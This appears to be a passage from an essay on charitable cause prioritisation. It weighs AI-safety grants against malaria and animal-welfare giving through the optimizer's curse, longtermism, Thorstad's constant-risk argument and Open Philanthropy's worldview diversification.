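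Averaging favours causes whose effects are uncertain. If a donor gives the two AI figures equal weight, the average is about 0.16 healthy years per dollar, five times the best result for malaria medicine, and almost all of it comes from the optimistic guess. Under expected value reasoning, the donor should accept that average, but a result from statistics gives a reason to be suspicious of it.

### The optimiser's curse

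When people estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best, they will usually be disappointed, because the option they choose is often one whose estimate was too high. This happens even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose three charities would each save 100 lives, and an evaluator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. At least one of the three gets an estimate of 150 about 70% of the time. The highest estimate will average 133 lives, a third more than the charity would really save.

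The problem is worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose a health charity is known to save 100 lives. Ten speculative projects would each save 50, but each estimate is equally likely to be 5, 50 or 500. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten appears to save 500 lives. A donor who picks the highest number will almost always choose a speculative project and save half as many people as the health charity would have.

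titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied this reasoning to rankings of threats to humanity. The pseudonymous blogger simulated a researcher who assesses 100 threats, most of them extremely unlikely to cause extinction. The researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth only about two thirds of the time. In the typical run, the threat that came top looked about 60,000 times as dangerous as it was.

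An error that large would defeat the case for spending on AI risk. Dividing Toby Ord's 10% estimate by 50,000 gives a risk of 0.0002%. Even if $1 billion removed that risk entirely, it would save only 16,000 people in expectation, at $62,500 each.

But the result depends heavily on titotal's assumptions. The commenter dan.pandori objected that the real threats in the simulation were too similar and the errors too large, so the errors were bound to determine the ranking. When titotal reran it with a wider range of threats and smaller errors, the typical overestimate fell to a factor of a little over 100. Correcting for that would still reduce a 10% estimate to about 0.1%, and $1 billion would then have to remove a fiftieth of the whole risk to match GiveWell's minimum.

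Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that the simulation contains almost no highly dangerous threats and doesn't let the researcher learn from new evidence. He added that various people had independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked it against other threats. But titotal suspects that many of them influenced one another and so share the same mistake. The sceptical superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%. Their estimate is a useful check because it is far below Ord's figure but nearly 2,000 times the 0.0002%.

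The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before looking into the option, and to pull harder when the estimate is rough. The weight that the new estimate keeps is

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

If the errors are twice as widely spread as the true values, the estimate keeps a fifth of its weight. A donor might expect AI grants to be as good as bednets, then see an estimate that they are 100 times as good. Because the errors multiply, the correction applies to the exponent, which reduces 10² to 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times as good. AI grants would still be ahead, but they would fall behind if the donor's initial expectation of them had been slightly lower.

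That starting point is hard to choose for projects against extinction. Jim Buhler, another commenter, noted that an evaluator who has studied many health programmes knows roughly how good a new one is likely to be. Nobody has a comparable record of projects against extinction. GiveWell makes a more modest correction for weak evidence. According to titotal, it divides its estimate for deworming pills by about eight because the estimate relies heavily on one trial. titotal asks how large the discount should be when there have been no trials, and could not find anyone who applies such a discount when estimating existential risks.

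Even with the curse, the option that looks best is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally rough, but donors should expect less from it than its estimate suggests. Evidence that arrives after the choice is free of this particular bias. An employer who hires the applicant with the best interview should expect to be a little disappointed, but can trust the evidence from the new employee's first year of work.

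Most of the evidence gathered since effective altruists chose AI as a cause is about how capable the systems have become, and very little is about how much a grant lowers the risk. Donors should therefore apply most of the discount to their estimates of what the money achieves.

### Whether safety money sped up AI

All these calculations assume that safety grants do no harm. Critics say that some grants made AI more dangerous by supporting work that helped companies build it faster, such as the method henryaj describes of training models on people's ratings.

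In 2017 Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI dealt with safety. Funding training programmes also risks helping AI companies, because graduates may take jobs there and work on whatever the companies need.

Defenders reply that the companies would have made the same advances anyway, perhaps a little later. The grant to OpenAI was small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. But even a small speedup could matter. Suppose that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. Bringing powerful AI forward by a day would then raise it by about 0.0027 points, more than the 0.002 points that $1 billion of grants must cut from that chance to match GiveWell's minimum.

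The same calculation supports grants that slow AI development, since a day's delay would be worth more than the $1 billion. But it works only for someone who thinks faster AI is bad on balance. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs far fewer donations. A donor who thought an AI takeover very unlikely might count AI arriving a day sooner as a benefit.

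Donors who fear an AI takeover can lower this risk by asking who else would want the results of the research they fund. An AI company gains little commercially from an outside investigation of its accidents, but a great deal from a technique that makes its models follow instructions more reliably. Redwood Research's work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems is harder to classify. It could prevent a disaster if companies were going to use such systems anyway, or it could lead them to start using the systems sooner.

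## Future people, moral uncertainty and how to divide a budget

Two donors can agree on how likely an AI takeover is and on how much a grant lowers that chance, and still want very different budgets. Suppose both think that $1 billion of AI grants cuts the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. For a donor who counts only people alive today, the grants cost $12,500 per life saved, about twice the most GiveWell will pay to save a young child, so that donor should give to malaria charities. For a donor who also counts everyone who might live later, the cost can fall to about $1 per life, so that donor should give to AI safety.

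### The argument from future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. At ten billion people per star, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay would still lose only a small fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore care far more about making technology safe than about getting it soon.

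The philosopher Hilary Greaves later worked with MacAskill on a more careful version. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the claim that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. Their argument has four premises:

1. Vastly more people may live in the future than are alive now.
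2. Those people's lives would be good on average, and they matter as much as ours.
3. Some things we can do now would change the odds for that whole future.
4. We should compare options by their expected value.

Estimates of how many people will live in the future depend on their assumptions. If humanity lasts a million years on Earth, with ten billion people born each century, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill think the expected number is at least 10²⁴, because people may settle other planets or create conscious computer minds. The moral premise, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

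The third premise is harder to defend, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a few states of the world, once reached, last for an extremely long time. Extinction is one, and rule by an AI system is another, since such a system could copy itself, never age and watch for rebellion. A small change in the odds of entering one of these states affects everything afterwards.

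They then compare what $100 buys. Spent on bednets, it saves 0.025 lives.

| Use of $100 | Lives gained if 10¹⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets in the smallest future, and it does so by a factor of 4,000. The figure for AI rests on two guesses that Greaves and MacAskill consider very cautious: that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports estimates of this kind, but AI safety would still come out ahead if the second guess were a thousand times too high.

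For longtermists, a takeover also differs from extinction because AI systems that seized control might go on to settle other star systems and create enormous numbers of conscious minds. How bad the takeover was would then depend partly on whether those minds were happy.

### Who loses if nobody is born

Many people feel no duty to bring happy people into existence. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and failing to create a person is bad for nobody. Extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

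Bostrom agreed that a donor's priorities change if only people already alive matter. Extinction would shorten the lives of people alive today by about 40 years on average, a harm in the same range as poverty and disease. Preventing it becomes "very important but not completely dominating". This view may also change which AI work a donor supports. If advanced technology could stop people from dying of old age, a donor who holds this view has a reason to want that technology soon, and might oppose a long pause in AI development that a longtermist would welcome.

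However, the person-affecting view has trouble with policies that affect who is born, and almost any large policy does this by changing who meets whom. Suppose a government buries waste that will poison people in 300 years. Those particular people would never have existed under a safer policy, so on a strict person-affecting view the waste harms nobody. Defenders can amend the view to count future suffering, but they then need to explain why the prospect of a miserable life counts against creating someone if the prospect of a happy life doesn't count in favour. Some philosophers accept this asymmetry, which matches what many people believe about having children.

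In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), Holden Karnofsky wrote that his intuitions were against giving great weight to people who might never exist. But he thought there was a well over 10% chance that he would eventually conclude that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than the present-day lives it would save.

In an expected value calculation, that doubt is enough to decide where the money goes. His 10% chance of a trillion times the value of the lives saved today averages out to 100 billion times that value. Even at one in a million, the average would be a million times that value, so someone who thinks longtermism is almost certainly false would still have to give as if it were true.

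### Tiny chances of vast value

Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for this kind of reasoning, in which a tiny chance of something valuable enough beats any certain but ordinary good. Matthews made a version of the objection to fanaticism in 2015, when he complained about Pascal's mugging. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how to treat very small probabilities, which is controversial.

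Whether AI grants are fanatical depends on how much money one considers. On one set of estimates, a $100 gift has one chance in a trillion of preventing a catastrophe, while ten million such gifts, or $1 billion, have one chance in 100,000. Refusing to be fanatical also has strange results. If donors ignored any chance below one in a billion, each of the ten million would judge their gift worthless, even though together they would achieve something that most governments would consider worth paying for.

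The objection has more force against the larger estimates of the future. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to the expected total, far more than any likelier outcome adds. A donor who finds this suspicious can use the 10¹⁴ figure, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. On that figure, asteroid and pandemic work are less cost-effective than bednets, but AI safety is not. The case for AI safety therefore depends on humanity lasting a very long time, but not on its settling the galaxy.

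### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that people who are very worried about extinction can't simply assume that humanity has a long future ahead. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts expected value reasoning and the full importance of future people, but still concludes that preventing extinction now may be worth far less than longtermists say.

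If humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, every year, it can expect to last about 1/*r* years. Thorstad uses a risk of 20% per century, in line with the high estimates many longtermists give, and contrasts it with 0.1%. The table converts both into yearly risks and applies them to the grants that cut the risk by one in 100,000 for $1 billion.

| Constant risk | Expected future (1/*r*) | Future lives at ten billion per century | Cost per future life |
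|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% a year (20% a century) | about 450 years | 45 billion | $2,200 |
| 0.001% a year (0.1% a century) | 100,000 years | 10 trillion | $10 |

At the higher risk, AI grants still cost less per life than the $6,400 at which GiveWell stops funding. But their advantage is now about threefold instead of thousands-fold, and a modest error in estimating what the grants achieve would eliminate it.

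Thorstad's most surprising result is about grants that remove a given fraction, *f*, of this century's risk. If *r* now stands for the risk per century, the gain in centuries of human life is

(*f* × *r*) × (1 ÷ *r*) = *f*

When the danger is greater, cutting it by a tenth prevents more catastrophes, but the survivors can also expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. A longtermist who persuades people that the world is in greater danger gives them no additional reason to donate, unless the danger will pass.

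Many longtermists believe that the risk of human extinction will fall. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out later anyway.

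Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a quick fall in risk unconvincing. People may grow wiser, but probably not hundreds of times more careful. Rich societies may spend more on safety, but new technology creates new dangers, including some from safety research itself. Colonies on Mars would survive an asteroid that struck Earth, but they would be unlikely to stop an AI system that had defeated everyone on Earth. He sets aside, as too large for his paper, the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, for example if a single well-meaning system took charge of preventing catastrophes. Donors who put AI first can reasonably object that they care most about this possibility.

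They also don't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 90% chance that it stays at 0.22% a year and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.001%. The expected future is then about 10,400 years, and the AI grants cost a little under $100 per life. Thorstad's argument weakens the case for these grants most for people who are nearly sure that the risk will stay high, and few people have good grounds for being that sure. It does show that anyone who claims the stakes are astronomical needs to explain why later centuries would be safer.

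### What animals change

For donors who don't count future people, animals can easily come first. GiveWell's least effective grants save a child's life for $6,400. If that child lives 60 more years, each year costs about $107. Even at the low end of Rethink Priorities' range, spending $107 on campaigns for chickens improves about 960 years of chicken life. These donors should therefore choose the chicken campaigns over malaria grants if they value improving a year of a chicken's life at more than roughly a thousandth of a healthy human year.

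Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) used more favourable estimates, of over 200 hens spared per dollar. It found that campaigns did 10,000 times as much good as bednets if a chicken's life counted as much as a human's, and 100 times as much if it counted a hundredth as much. If chickens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. He thought the right weight for a chicken's life was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two causes were about equally good.

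Whether animals count matters less to longtermists, because they think the far future matters much more than today's farms or diseases. Karnofsky thought that longtermists who cared about animals and those who didn't would support much the same grants. But the argument from future people assumes that the future is good on balance. If animals count and animal farming keeps growing, the future could contain more misery than happiness, and longtermists should then worry about how animals are treated as well as whether humanity survives.

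A donor who is unsure how much a chicken matters might average her estimates, but the result depends on the unit she uses. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth 100 chicken lives or a million. If she measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth either 0.01 or 0.000001, which averages to about 0.005, so a human is worth about 200 chickens. If she measures everything in chicken lives, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens on average. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the first gives chickens about 2,500 times as much weight relative to humans. Open Philanthropy considered this one of the main reasons not to judge every grant on a single scale.

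### Why a small donor should pick one cause

Suppose someone with $1,000 to give estimates, after weighing these doubts, that a dollar does three units of good in AI safety and two in malaria prevention. Her gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in either field, so her last dollar would do as much good as her first. Splitting the money evenly would therefore do 500 fewer units of good than giving it all to AI safety. If she wants to do the most expected good, she should give everything to the cause with the higher estimate.

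Investors spread their money because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help, but this reason doesn't apply to donors. A donor doesn't go bankrupt if her gift achieves nothing, and the people she might have helped gain nothing from her playing safe. Karnofsky thought that dividing money among worldviews made no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000.

A donor with hundreds of millions of dollars can use up the best grants. Karnofsky's rough guess was that in causes such as AI and farmed animals, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten causes, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Putting all the money into the best cause yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while dividing it equally yields 5 + 9 = 14. If returns fall at the same rate throughout, the ideal split gives the best cause a little over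 half the money and yields nearly 16.

Concentrating a budget on the best cause beats splitting it equally only if that cause is more than nine times as good as the others. Longtermists who accept the argument from future people think AI safety is thousands of times as good, so they will need a reason other than diminishing returns to spread their money.

### How Open Philanthropy divided its money

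Karnofsky's answer was worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several worldviews instead of giving everything to the one judged best. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable moral and empirical beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Someone may favour bednets because they doubt long chains of reasoning, because they care most about people alive now, or for both reasons.

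Karnofsky supported it partly with a thought experiment in which people with different values must agree on rules for giving before they know which of them will be rich. They might well agree that anyone who ends up with a vast fortune should spend some of it on the others' causes. By his estimate of falling returns, the rich person would lose at most half of what they could achieve for their own cause, while the others' causes would gain enormously. He also saw practical benefits in working on several causes, since a funder that does so has staff ready if its opinions change, can help donors with different values, and sees some results even if its long shots fail.

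In January 2018 Open Philanthropy turned the idea into a plan. It would divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. One would aim to improve the long-term future, one to help people in the near term, and one to help both people and animals in the near term. It expected to give at least half of its capital to the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which at the time meant GiveWell's recommendations. The 10% came from the board's judgment rather than a calculation. Its members, including Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Tuna, felt that it would be wrong to give almost nothing to people in obvious need. Some also feared that a funder with only ambitious, speculative projects could easily deceive itself.

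The actual budget for 2025 was close to this. AI and biosecurity got 42% of Coefficient Giving's money, and GiveWell got about 10%.

### Votes, lotteries and bargains

Philosophers have proposed other ways to act when unsure which moral theory is right. One is to give each theory votes in proportion to one's confidence in it, but a theory with 51% of the votes would then get the whole budget. A lottery with the same weights avoids this by choosing at random which theory to follow. Over hundreds of grants, the result is much the same as giving each theory a fixed share of the budget.

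Bargaining starts with shares as well, but lets the theories trade. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows why trade matters. Suppose a funder gives health and AI the same amounts every year, and that the next $10 million would achieve the following:

| | Units of health benefit | Units of AI benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10 | 2 |
| Year two | 4 | 8 |

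If the funder moves $10 million from AI to health in year one and the same amount from health to AI in year two, health gains 10 units and then loses 4, while AI loses 2 and then gains 8. Each cause ends up 6 units ahead of where fixed shares would leave it, so both worldviews do better. Nobody has to decide how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other, so even people who think the two can't be compared should prefer the trade.

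Open Philanthropy had recognised part of this problem. In its 2018 plan, it wrote that there might be agreements between worldviews. For instance, the long-term bucket would get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be higher than expected, and less if it was lower. Sempere regards such agreements as a partial fix. He argues that the terms would depend on how stubbornly each side bargained, and that a funder would do better to decide how much it values each outcome and apply those values every year.

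That advice assumes that a funder has one consistent set of values to discover. Someone who is drawn to several moral views may find that dividing the money describes their values better than any exchange rate would. It is also simpler to change when each bucket's money is spent than to trade between buckets. In the example, the funder could save the AI bucket's $10 million from year one to spend in year two, and borrow from the later health budget to spend more on health in year one. Both buckets would gain the same 6 units as they would from trading. A foundation with billions in reserve can do this easily, and Open Philanthropy's plan already allowed the timing of spending to be set separately for each bucket.

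The greater difficulty is spotting good years. Sempere admits that estimates of what grants achieve are fairly advanced for global health, just beginning for animals and very rudimentary for the long-term future. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a funder of this size. Until those exist, stable budgets at least let staff plan ahead. A trade based on bad estimates could leave both causes worse off.

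### When the AI budget grows sixfold

Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are on course to be six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, and its support for GiveWell is growing even faster.

| Coefficient Giving's money | 2024 | 2026 (scenario) | Share in 2024 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $1 billion | 26% | 37% |
| GiveWell | $108 million | $1 billion | 17% | 37% |
| Everything else | $374 million | $700 million | 58% | 26% |

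Someone who maximises expected value and counts future people should welcome the growth in AI funding and object to the movement's other spending. By the movement's rough formula, six times the spending makes the next dollar a sixth as useful, which would reduce a lead of 4,000 to one to about 670 to one. On this view, the billion for GiveWell should have gone to AI too, if staff could find grants that did any good at all. Greaves and MacAskill warn that neglectedness is crucial to their argument, and they wrote when Open Philanthropy was spending less than $30 million a year on AI. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, add that the standard case might no longer hold if the world spent, say, 2% of its output on such risks. But that would be over $2 trillion a year, more than a thousand times what effective altruists spend on AI.

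A donor who counts only people alive today should be much more cautious. If AI grants saved a life for $2,000 in 2024, then, other things being equal, spending six times as much would raise the cost per life to $12,000, and malaria charities would be the better choice.

If moral theories voted on how to divide the budget, its size would not affect the result. The split would stay the same until the funder's beliefs changed enough to produce a new majority, and then all the money would move at once. If each cause had a fixed share, AI funding could grow sixfold only if funding for every other cause did too. Instead, the causes other than AI and GiveWell are getting more dollars than in 2024 but less than half their former share, so someone has changed the shares.

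Bargaining between the two worldviews could justify such a change. If powerful AI may be only a few years away, money for AI risk is worth more now than later, and advocates of global health could lend some of their share in return for a larger one afterwards. But a promise of money after transformative AI arrives is worth little to them, because nobody will repay the loan if AI takes over, and global health may need far fewer donations if the transition goes well. They therefore have their own reason to want money early, and the two sides could agree to draw down the fortune faster so that both spend more now. The 2026 budget looks much like the result of such an agreement, although Coefficient Giving attributes the increase for health to the donations it expects from others.
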